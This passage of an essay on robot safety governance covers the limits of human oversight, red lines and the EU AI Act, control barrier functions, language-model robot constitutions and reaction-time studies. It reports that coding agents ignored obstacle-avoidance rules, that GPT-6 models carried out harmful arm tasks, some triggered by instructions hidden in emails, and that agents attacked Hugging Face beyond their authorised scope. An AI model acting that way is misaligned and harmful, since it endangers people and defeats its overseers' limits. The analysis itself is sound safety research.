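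His first finding was that the evidence did not support the policies. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. They followed bad advice, overrode good advice, and often did no better when they were given explanations for the advice. There were exceptions, such as an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

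The other finding was that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility from the leaders who adopt them to the staff who operate them. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, yet by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to deploy it. A vendor can advertise a machine as better than people and, when critics object, point to the person who supervises it.

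Green's evidence comes mostly from advisory software, such as scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A judge may never learn whether she was right to ignore a score, while a nurse can see a robot rolling towards a drip stand. Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His argument therefore counts against having a nurse approve each lift, but much less against having a manager review a week of incidents and take the robot out of service. He does think much of his analysis applies outside government.

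### Making the institution prove its case

Green wants the institution to justify the whole arrangement before using it, not simply to remove the human. An agency would first ask whether the use is too objectionable for any level of accuracy to excuse. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far people can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. The algorithm's role should be smaller when the task needs more judgement or the algorithm is less trustworthy.

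If the agency still wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show that the combination improves decisions. Developers would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, then test the professionals who would do the work. The agency would publish its case and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved it. Monitoring would continue afterwards. Everyone would assume that the oversight did not work unless evidence showed otherwise.

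A public hospital could adapt this to the lifting robot fairly easily. It would first have to explain why it should use a robot to lift patients instead of buying better hoists or hiring more staff. Volunteers would then supervise lifts of a weighted dummy while the testers introduced faults such as a slipping strap. Nurses would repeat the trial at four in the morning with other work to do. If they missed most of the slipping straps, the hospital could not count their approval as a safeguard, and would have to redesign the lift or give up the robot.

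This would put the burden of proof on the people with the most power over the decision. But the trials cost money. Private care homes also have no elected council to approve their purchases, so a regulator or a residents' committee would have to do so.

### Keeping the overseer, with conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed. They reply that nobody should dismiss human oversight before saying what would make it effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

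- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to stay attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight

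The night nurse has some causal power because she can press "refuse". She lacks epistemic access because nobody told her about the update. Her intentions are fine, but her self-control is doubtful by the time the robot asks for her approval a thirtieth time. A checklist of buttons and certificates would not reveal her lack of information or her doubtful self-control.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This links the two halves of the sceptics' complaint. If the nurse could not have known the lift was dangerous, her approval protected nobody, and for the same reason it would be wrong to blame her for the fall. Several people can meet the conditions at once, so the home's manager may be responsible too.

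One example shows how easily people overestimate causal power. An overseer sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button. Sterz and colleagues count this as a real decision, even though it is almost a reflex. But if the robot's arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake, it would hit the worker anyway. The overseer would then have what they call a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to make a difference.

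They also found that some safeguards can either help or hinder oversight. Having to justify her decisions may make an overseer more careful, but having to file a report every time she overrules the machine may lead her to let a bad decision pass. Another weak point is that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has no direct equivalent of the condition on intentions. A ward manager who must both oversee the robot and meet a target for lifts per shift has a conflict of interest that Article 14 does not mention.

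The account's main weakness is that it does not say how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a stop button may be enough for one machine and not for another. Their paper is conceptual, and they say many of the links they draw between working conditions and effective oversight still need testing.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops and theories of work design, connects the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. Stimulating work and some autonomy should support self-control, and a role that people find meaningful may encourage fitting intentions, although no job design can rule out ill will. The nurse's thirty identical requests are an example of what to avoid.

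In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how responsible overseers feel, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. This fits the idea that responsibility depends on knowledge and causal power, but it concerns what people felt, and a court or an employer might still blame overseers who had no meaningful choice. The study recommends that designers who want overseers to prevent harm give them a meaningful choice and a real chance to stop it.

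### Which disputes evidence could settle

Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less about what good oversight would look like than about how often people could provide it, given training and better-designed jobs. Much of their disagreement is factual, and experiments can measure how many faults nurses catch, how many good lifts they cancel by mistake, and whether practice maintains their skills. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

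Even with better measurements, people could disagree about who deserves the blame. Suppose everyone agreed that an attentive nurse catches six dangerous lifts in ten, and a patient falls during one that she missed. They could blame the nurse because she accepted the role, the home because it relied on a safeguard that fails four times in ten, or the maker because its robot needed so much watching. Product liability law may decide who pays without settling that disagreement.

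Green's claim that oversight rules let leaders escape responsibility is only partly empirical. Researchers could study whether managers choose robots less carefully when they can name an overseer. But Green also argues that even flawless oversight would make it harder to hold leaders to account for a system they should never have adopted, and experiments on nurses could not refute that. Whose reasons the robot should track is not an empirical question either. Somebody has to decide, preferably before the robot is used on the ward, whether a patient's "stop" outranks her physiotherapist's advice.

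## Red lines and how they are written down

Advocates of red lines want to settle some questions before a robot reaches the ward, so that nurses don't have to decide them at the bedside and managers can't overturn the answers under pressure. An outright ban on an act needs a good reason, because a robot's maker may sometimes be right to accept a risk in return for a benefit.

### Why forbid an act instead of weighing it

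Engineers usually improve robots by learning from failures. If a gripper drops a box, they can study the log and make the next version grip better. This doesn't work when nobody can repair the damage from the first failure. For example, a care-home resident whom a robot has talked into giving away her savings may die before a court gets them back. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, made a similar precautionary argument about AI in general. He said countries urgently need to agree on which risks are intolerable because AI's future is so uncertain and the stakes are so high.

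Weighing benefits against risks also leads to exceptions. Suppose a chain of care homes lets managers override a robot's safety rule whenever the benefit seems to exceed the risk. Each override saves time but has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring someone. After 50 overrides, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 39 per cent, even though each manager could defend her decision. The people who decide also tend to gain from allowing exceptions, since the home saves on wages and the maker sells robots.

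Competitors and governments can coordinate more easily on a flat ban than on a limit to acceptable risk. A company can find out fairly quickly whether a rival's robot claims to be human, but the two could argue for years about whether the rival accepts too much risk. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an international campaign, adds that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, and it expects a common treaty to stop companies from moving to the least strict country.

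A ban also blocks the cases where the banned act would do good. A patient with dementia might calm down faster if a robot pretended to be her former nurse, but a ban on impersonation rules that out. Red lines are therefore better suited to acts that seldom do good and can do serious harm than to the everyday risks of a moving robot arm.

### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they called for a ban on developing AI systems that can autonomously replicate, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. They also wanted domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce these red lines, according to the summary in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial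 Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024).

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a later statement from the dialogues that would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross these lines. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a robot maker under the same requirement would have to show before sale that its companion robot does not deceive users, rather than wait for complaints.

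The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage it, and more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign doesn't endorse specific red lines and leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats, but it calls for any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it.

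The campaign is about advanced AI, not robots. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists red lines in seven areas, proposed by participants at one of the campaign's expert meetings. Most of the areas concern dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but one covers manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety, which is close to the harm a companion robot could cause. Some of the campaign's own examples would also apply to ordinary service robots. These would require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, avoid hidden or manipulative interactions with children, and allow people to terminate them immediately after a loss of control.

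The end-of-2026 deadline will probably pass without an agreement. The campaign's timetable was more modest than its headline demand: by then it hoped for either the start of a UN resolution or a ministerial statement opening treaty talks. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That month Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would oppose any global system for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

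### Uses, behaviour and outcomes

The campaign distinguishes bans on how people use AI from bans on what AI systems do. Rules for robots need a third category for bans on particular results, whatever causes them. The choice of category affects who has to obey a rule and when anyone can check compliance.

| The line forbids | Example | Who has to comply | When an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
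| A use | Employing a robot to read the moods of staff | Mainly the deployer | Before use, from settings and contracts |
| A machine behaviour | Claiming to be human | Mainly the maker | Before sale, by testing the robot |
| An outcome | Pressing on a person beyond a set force | Everyone whose decisions affect the result | By measurement before use, or after an injury |

Outcome lines are the broadest, since a maker cannot escape them by causing the same injury in a new way. But unless someone can measure the outcome safely in advance, they help only after somebody has been hurt. The categories also overlap. If a maker designs a robot to claim that it is human, the claim is both a behaviour of the robot and a use the maker has chosen.

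Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices. It has applied since February 2025 and mainly restricts how AI is used. It forbids AI that materially distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to cause it. It also forbids AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

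Suppose a companion robot tells an 85-year-old with dementia that it will "die" unless she renews its subscription. That is deceptive and exploits her condition, so it could fall under either ban. But if the subscription costs five euros a month, a court might decide that the harm was not significant. If she turned off her heating to pay for it, the case for significant harm would be much stronger.

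Article 5 also forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. The ban therefore allows a warehouse robot to warn that a worker looks exhausted, but not to tell her manager that she looks resentful.

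A care home is both the resident's home and the nurse's workplace, so this ban affects them differently. The robot may infer from a resident's voice that she is sad, provided the Act's high-risk duties are met, but it probably breaks the ban if it does the same to the nurse beside her. The maker could restrict emotion recognition to residents, but the robot would then have to work out who is speaking before it analyses the voice.

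### The parts of a usable red line

An inspector would struggle to check a robot against the sentence "robots must not harm people". Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor*, an opinion article by a member of another red-lines initiative, argues that boundaries must become technical requirements that outsiders can test. It points out that a commitment to human oversight does not show that anyone can interrupt the system.

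A usable red line specifies who it binds, which act it forbids, the threshold and how to measure it, any exceptions, and what happens after a breach. The table gives these details for two general principles. Its force limit is an illustrative figure for a worker's hand.

| Part | "Must not harm people", at a shared workbench | "Must not manipulate an elderly user", as far as it goes |
|---|---|---|
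| Who is bound | The company that installs the arm | The robot's maker |
| Act | Letting the arm strike or trap a worker's hand too hard | Making the robot plead, feign distress or invent a deadline when a user refuses an offer |
| Threshold | 150 newtons | A single instance |
| Measurement | A force gauge as stiff as a hand, at full speed and with the heaviest load | Scripted conversations before sale, then checks of stored conversations |
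| Exceptions | None in automatic operation | None for sales |
| Consequence | The arm stays off until it passes a new test | The maker disables the sales feature until it passes a new test |

The force limit is easy to check, and two inspectors using the same gauge should get nearly the same result. But it covers much less than the principle it came from, because a robot arm that stays within the limit can still spill hot soup on someone. Experts also had to weigh how much pain or injury to tolerate before they could set the limit and treat it as absolute.

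The rewritten ban on manipulation works for the tactics it names, because testers can refuse the robot's offer in several hundred ways and see whether it pleads. It stops working when the drafters try to cover manipulation in general, partly because good care uses many of the same techniques. "Your daughter would be so pleased" may be kind when a robot says it to get a resident to drink water, and manipulative when it says it to get her to buy a premium service. To tell these apart, an inspector has to judge the robot's purpose and the resident's interests, and a transcript may not show either.

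Measuring how a robot's remark affects sales does not show whether the remark manipulated a particular user. Suppose that, in a large trial, 12 per cent of users buy the premium service when the robot describes it neutrally, and 20 per cent buy it when the robot first says how much it enjoys their company. The remark has persuaded about eight users in every hundred, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing what each buyer would have done had the robot not made it. The difference does not prove manipulation either, since a clearer explanation of the service might have raised sales just as much.

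A longer list of forbidden tactics would help for a while, but a controller that learns from sales could find an unlisted tactic. It therefore makes sense to ban the known tactics outright and keep a general prohibition, like the one in Article 5, that courts can apply case by case. China's planned ban on robots that foster emotional dependence will probably need both kinds of rule.

### A distance limit that the controller enforces

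Once a line has a number, engineers can build it into the robot's control system. Control barrier functions do this by keeping the robot inside a set of safe states. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and *d* is its distance from the nearest person in metres, then

*h* = *d* − 0.5

The robot may reduce *h*, but only slowly when *h* is small. The rule is

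d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where the gain *γ* sets how quickly the robot may use up its spare distance. When the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*. With a gain of 1 per second, the rule becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 0.5.

| Distance from the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

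A robot that always approaches at the highest permitted speed loses about 63 per cent of its spare distance each second. If it starts 1.5 metres away, it has 1.0 metre to spare before it reaches the 0.5-metre margin. It has 0.37 metres left after one second, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. In theory it never reaches the margin.

The learned controller can still plan the task, but a filter between it and the motors acts as what machine-safety engineers call the monitor. When a proposed movement would break the rule, the filter substitutes the closest movement that complies. The rule limits only how fast the gap between robot and person closes, so a robot 0.7 metres from someone may still move sideways past them at a useful speed, whereas a simple protective stop would halt it.

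The designer has to choose a gain that the robot's brakes can handle. With a gain of 1, a robot 1.5 metres away and approaching at the maximum allowed speed has to slow down at 1 metre per second squared. With a gain of 2, it may approach at 2.0 metres per second from the same distance, but has to brake four times as hard. If its brakes are too weak for the gain, the calculation allows speeds at which the robot cannot slow down in time.

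A person's speed towards the robot also counts against the allowance. If someone walks towards the robot at 0.6 metres per second, then at 1.5 metres the robot may approach at only 0.4 metres per second. If they walk at 1.6 metres per second, the robot has to retreat at 0.6. If a wall blocks its retreat, no available movement satisfies the rule. The mathematical guarantee holds only while the robot has a safe option, so designers have to decide separately what it should do when it has none.

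### Rules in ordinary language

Barrier functions need a quantity such as distance, speed or force. Many sensible rules, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, involve no such quantity. When someone asked roboticists in 2009 why they did not build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, they replied, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Engineers can now give a robot such rules in words, because its planning software often includes a language model.

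*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes giving a model a "constitution", a set of rules for safe behaviour, as text before each request. The model then answers whether carrying out the instruction would violate the constitution.

AI wrote most of the rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, a model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. An automatic process merges thousands of rules into a shorter list. The model also generates cases in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people could stop a robot surgeon from making a cut that saves a life, so the amended rule requires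 the robot to minimise harm.

This work's benchmark, ASIMOV, measures how often a model's judgments match people's on whether an instruction is undesirable. Its questions come from altered photographs, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues also ran an "adversary" version that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model by 2026.

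| Rules | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The average overstates how much constitutions helped in normal operation, where the best of these added only 4.1 percentage points. Without a constitution, the model also had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous and easier for the adversary prompt to reverse. Even with the winning constitution, the model's judgments differed from people's on one instruction in eight. That constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, which is too long for a care-home manager to review and slow for a robot to process.

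The adversary results do support one piece of drafting advice, which is to write specific rules. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that these hold up better because they leave less to the model's own sense of right and wrong. A model with reversed values can misread "do what a good person would do" more easily than a ban on leaving a fenced area. Specific rules can still misfire. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects.

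Sermanet and colleagues also tested constitutions as a second check on a model that an attacker had already taken over. In seven dangerous driving situations, several constitutions caught every harmful command, but the model also caught them all without a constitution when it had better prompts. Catching all seven is also weak evidence, because a check that misses a third of such commands would still catch all seven about one time in 17. The researchers did not intend these constitutions for uses that require safety guarantees.

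### Newer tests of written rules

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 images that each come with a rule about the robot's body. A rule might say that the robot can lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and must not lift anything heavier. The model has to point to the objects it may pick up, and it violates the rule if it points to a forbidden one.

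When the danger was described in words, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. But the best score for judging how an action would affect the danger was 74 per cent, and recognition of risks was worse in video. On the rules about the robot's body, violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, so even the best model broke the rule in about 63 of the 164 images.

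In the same videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time, so a late estimate could easily lead to a collision. Newer models probably do better. Jindal and colleagues found that extra reasoning time and training on physical constraints both helped.

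The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic-v1, came out on 30 July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control whole humanoids (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It tests the planning model that directs a robot's movement software, using tasks closer to a robot's work than questions about photographs. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating constraints, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoid giving the movement software tasks it cannot do, and ask for human help when an instruction is unclear.

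*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. It also reports that the model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. These are Google's results for its own product. *ARC* (2026) makes ASIMOV one of three layers of checks for deployed robots. It calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the test evaluates a model but doesn't certify the robot or settle what the robot may do at a particular site. A hospital, for example, would still need to know how quickly its robot brakes on the hospital's floors.

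### Why an instruction is not a limit

Google does not present these models as safety devices. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's information sheet, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that stopping when a person enters the work area is a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a design in which reasoning about safety is one layer and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance.

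Two experiments described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, support this caution. In one, coding agents controlling a robot were instructed to avoid obstacles, but they displaced obstacles in most episodes and treated finishing the task as their only goal. In the other, GPT-6-series models controlled an arm in 36 tasks in which people could come to harm through ignorance, malice or instructions hidden in material such as emails. No model refused, and the harmful attempt succeeded in 72 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra also completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks that researchers tried on a physical arm, with one trial each.

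Leading AI models also acted outside their authorised scope in 2026 on tasks that involved no robot. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The leaders who signed the Finnish president's call for human control of AI cited that attack. These incidents show that a capable model can go beyond its limits even after being told what they are. They cannot be used to estimate how often a robot would break a rule, because the tasks and the machines were different.

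An enforced limit, such as a locked door to the medicine room, works even when the model fails to follow instructions. A written rule against entering the room works only if the model retains the rule, recognises the room and complies. Written rules are still useful for concerns that no lock or speed limit can cover, as with the peanuts, but a designer should expect some of them to fail.

### Objections to red lines

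Critics say that red lines are vague. For example, a robot maker cannot tell from the Beijing statement's ban on seeking power whether a fleet that requests more charging stations is seeking power. Defenders can reply that laws often begin with broad words, such as "negligence", which courts and standards then make more precise. That is fair, but it weakens one of the main arguments for red lines, which is that flat rules are meant to avoid disputes about degree. A broad ban leads to the same disputes, at least until someone sets a threshold and a test.

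Another complaint is that governments draw the lines too late. The Global Call cites forecasts that AI systems could be able to replicate autonomously on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If treaty talks begin in 2027, AI systems could already have this ability by the time a ban takes effect. Home robots have a similar problem, because companies are already selling humanoids while China's ethics standard for them is at the planning stage.

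A red line can still help after the thing it bans already exists. The campaign points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of existing weapons. Robots are easier to correct in one respect, because a maker can remove a manipulative sales script from every robot overnight with a software update. But an update cannot return the money users already spent, and if the maker has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to write one.

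The most serious technical objection is that the robot must perceive the situation correctly before it can obey. If the barrier function's sensor reports 1.5 metres when the real distance is 1.2, the filter permits an approach at 1.0 metre per second where the limit should be 0.7. A designer who knows the largest likely error can add it to the margin, but this does not protect a person the sensor misses completely, because the filter then has no distance to act on. Written rules fail in the same way when a model mistakes a sleeping patient for a pile of laundry.

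Separate sensors of different kinds reduce this risk, since a laser scanner may detect someone a camera misses. A robot can stay within some red lines without perceiving anything, because its designer can remove the ability to cross them. An arm with weak enough motors cannot exceed the force limit, and a robot without a microphone cannot analyse a nurse's voice. A companion robot with no payment system cannot take an order from a user whose confusion it fails to notice, although it could still persuade her to phone her bank.

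## Whether people can notice a fault and act in time

When a robot's sensors miss someone, or its software misclassifies a sleeping patient as laundry, the last safeguard is often a person with a stop button. How much protection that person adds depends on whether and how quickly they react, and experiments have measured both.

### From noticing to pressing the button

Before a robot begins to stop, someone has to notice a movement, understand that it is wrong, decide to intervene and press the button. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) treated noticing and understanding as a single step, perception. People typically perceive a signal in 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, but may take longer if the arm is small, slow or hard to see against its background, or if they are busy with their own work. Helander and colleagues gave no typical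 time for deciding, and warned that experiments may not be able to separate it from perception.

People can press an emergency stop button quickly once they start to reach for it. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 men who watched a robot repeat a task and hit a stop button when the robot moved erratically. Collins measured from when a man's hand left its resting place. The movement took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, and was fastest with a large button on the front of the control unit. A better button therefore saves about 0.06 seconds, much less than the time people take to work out what they are seeing.

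Helander and colleagues measured whole response times of 0.25 to 0.40 seconds in nine men who had practised and were waiting for the arm to overshoot. A 1984 experiment that the paper describes came closer to a real surprise. People pressed a button to raise a robot, and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, or 1.42 seconds if we add two standard deviations to allow for slow responses. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second, then the American and international limit for slow operation, travels about 35 centimetres, and the face of a worker programming the robot might be only 20 to 30 centimetres away.

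People react even more slowly when they are busy with another task. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, had people rest a hand on a small industrial robot and press a stop key when it started to move. They took about 0.4 seconds when they had a finger at the key, nothing else to do and less than ten seconds to wait. They took 0.7 seconds when the hand they pressed with was away from the key, and 0.9 seconds when they also read during a wait of two or three minutes. People who had to rely on the sound of the motor missed the start in 30 per cent of trials at half a metre and 50 per cent at 1.5 metres, although the room was no noisier than an office.

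Fukaya then compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four in their early twenties, using a larger robot. Some of the older people were as quick as the young ones, but others were much slower. For people doing mental arithmetic at the same time, the reaction time with an allowance of three standard deviations was 0.86 seconds in the older group and 0.56 in the younger. An arm approaching at 1 metre per second reaches someone half a metre away in 0.5 seconds.

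### What the delay means in metres

If a person needs 1.5 seconds to press a button and an arm moves at 2 metres per second, the arm can travel 3 metres before the stop begins, and further while it brakes. Fukaya's larger robot could reach 1.4 metres in any direction, so an arm of that size could sweep across its whole working area before the stop begins. A delivery robot moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 45 centimetres in the same time. If a nurse were two metres ahead of it, a colleague could press the button in time, or the nurse could step aside.

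Studies of drivers give the largest set of measurements. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which 4,556 participants had to take back control of a car after an alert or a critical event. Almost all the studies used simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so some drivers were slow because they had no reason to hurry. The average in urgent situations was 2.25 seconds.

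Even the average takeover time in urgent cases is optimistic as a design figure. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that averages hide some drivers who took much longer, and that takeover time does not measure how well people drove afterwards. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may still steer into the wrong lane. The table allows ten seconds for a remote supervisor because, unlike a driver sitting in the vehicle and facing the road, the supervisor first has to open a video feed.

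| Who responds | Time | Slow delivery robot, 0.3 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s | Fast arm, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised person waiting for the fault | 0.3 s | 0.09 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Slow response at a robot's controls | 1.5 s | 0.45 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Average driver taking over a car | 2.7 s | 0.8 m | 2.7 m | 5.4 m |
| Remote supervisor who opens a video feed | 10 s | 3.0 m | 10 m | 20 m |

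### People who watch and do not intervene

Reaction times are recorded only for people who react, so they don't show how often people miss a failure. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how often people notice that automation has failed. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group detected substantially fewer of the system's failures than those in the variable group.

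When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This is some of the better evidence for human oversight, and it weakens Bainbridge's warning about attention, although half-hour sessions are weak evidence about a night shift. It also suggests that a hospital makes the person supervising its robots less effective if it has her answer the ward telephones as well.

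*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three Volvo Cars experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. Each driver spent half an hour in a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. The test car braked by itself in only one experiment. In the other two, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking straight at it.

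The drivers who crashed had received instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Five of the 16 people with written instructions crashed (31 per cent), as did 16 of the 60 who had also attended a class about a week earlier (27 per cent). The class seems to have made little difference, though the groups were small and met different obstacles. Several drivers noticed the bag and knew what it was, but said they had trusted the car to avoid it and thought the decision was up to the car. Some also doubted that a crash on a test track could hurt them, so the rate might be lower on a public road.

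People may trust a robot even after watching it fail. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a Georgia Tech paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had entered through. All 26 people in the main test followed it, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

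In smaller follow-up tests, the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists innocent explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, felt it was polite to follow, or thought the experiment required it. But visitors to a hospital could also follow a robot out of politeness, or because they assume someone in charge wants them to.

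### Newer studies of robots and AI agents

Recent research on software agents has also found that people can check a system's work without detecting its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence barely changed from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. After a robot bumps into someone in a crowd, a hospital technician could make the same mistake by watching it complete ten trips along an empty corridor and declaring it fit for use.

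*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work, so they have to supervise while the agent is running. The argument is stronger for robots, because a robot may already have fallen by the time anyone reviews its work. But supervising a robot while it runs again depends on human reaction time. Developers of software agents often deal with this problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A learned robot controller that makes one decision a second would reach ten steps in ten seconds.

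Some results favour oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone, with both real and simulated users. Communication problems meant the simulated users needed more steps, and extra steps matter more beside a moving machine than in an office.

Human review can also make a system more reliable, but a system's accuracy does not show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For both to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If a fleet of robots made 1,000 decisions a shift, people would have to review 392 of them with the first system and 296 with the second. At a minute each, the reviews would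 take about six and a half hours for the first system and just under five for the second.

Fewer studies have involved robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and redirected it when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices, intermediates and experts differed in when they stepped in and how they decided to. A robot maker that tests oversight with its own engineers may therefore learn little about how well a care home's staff would supervise the robot.

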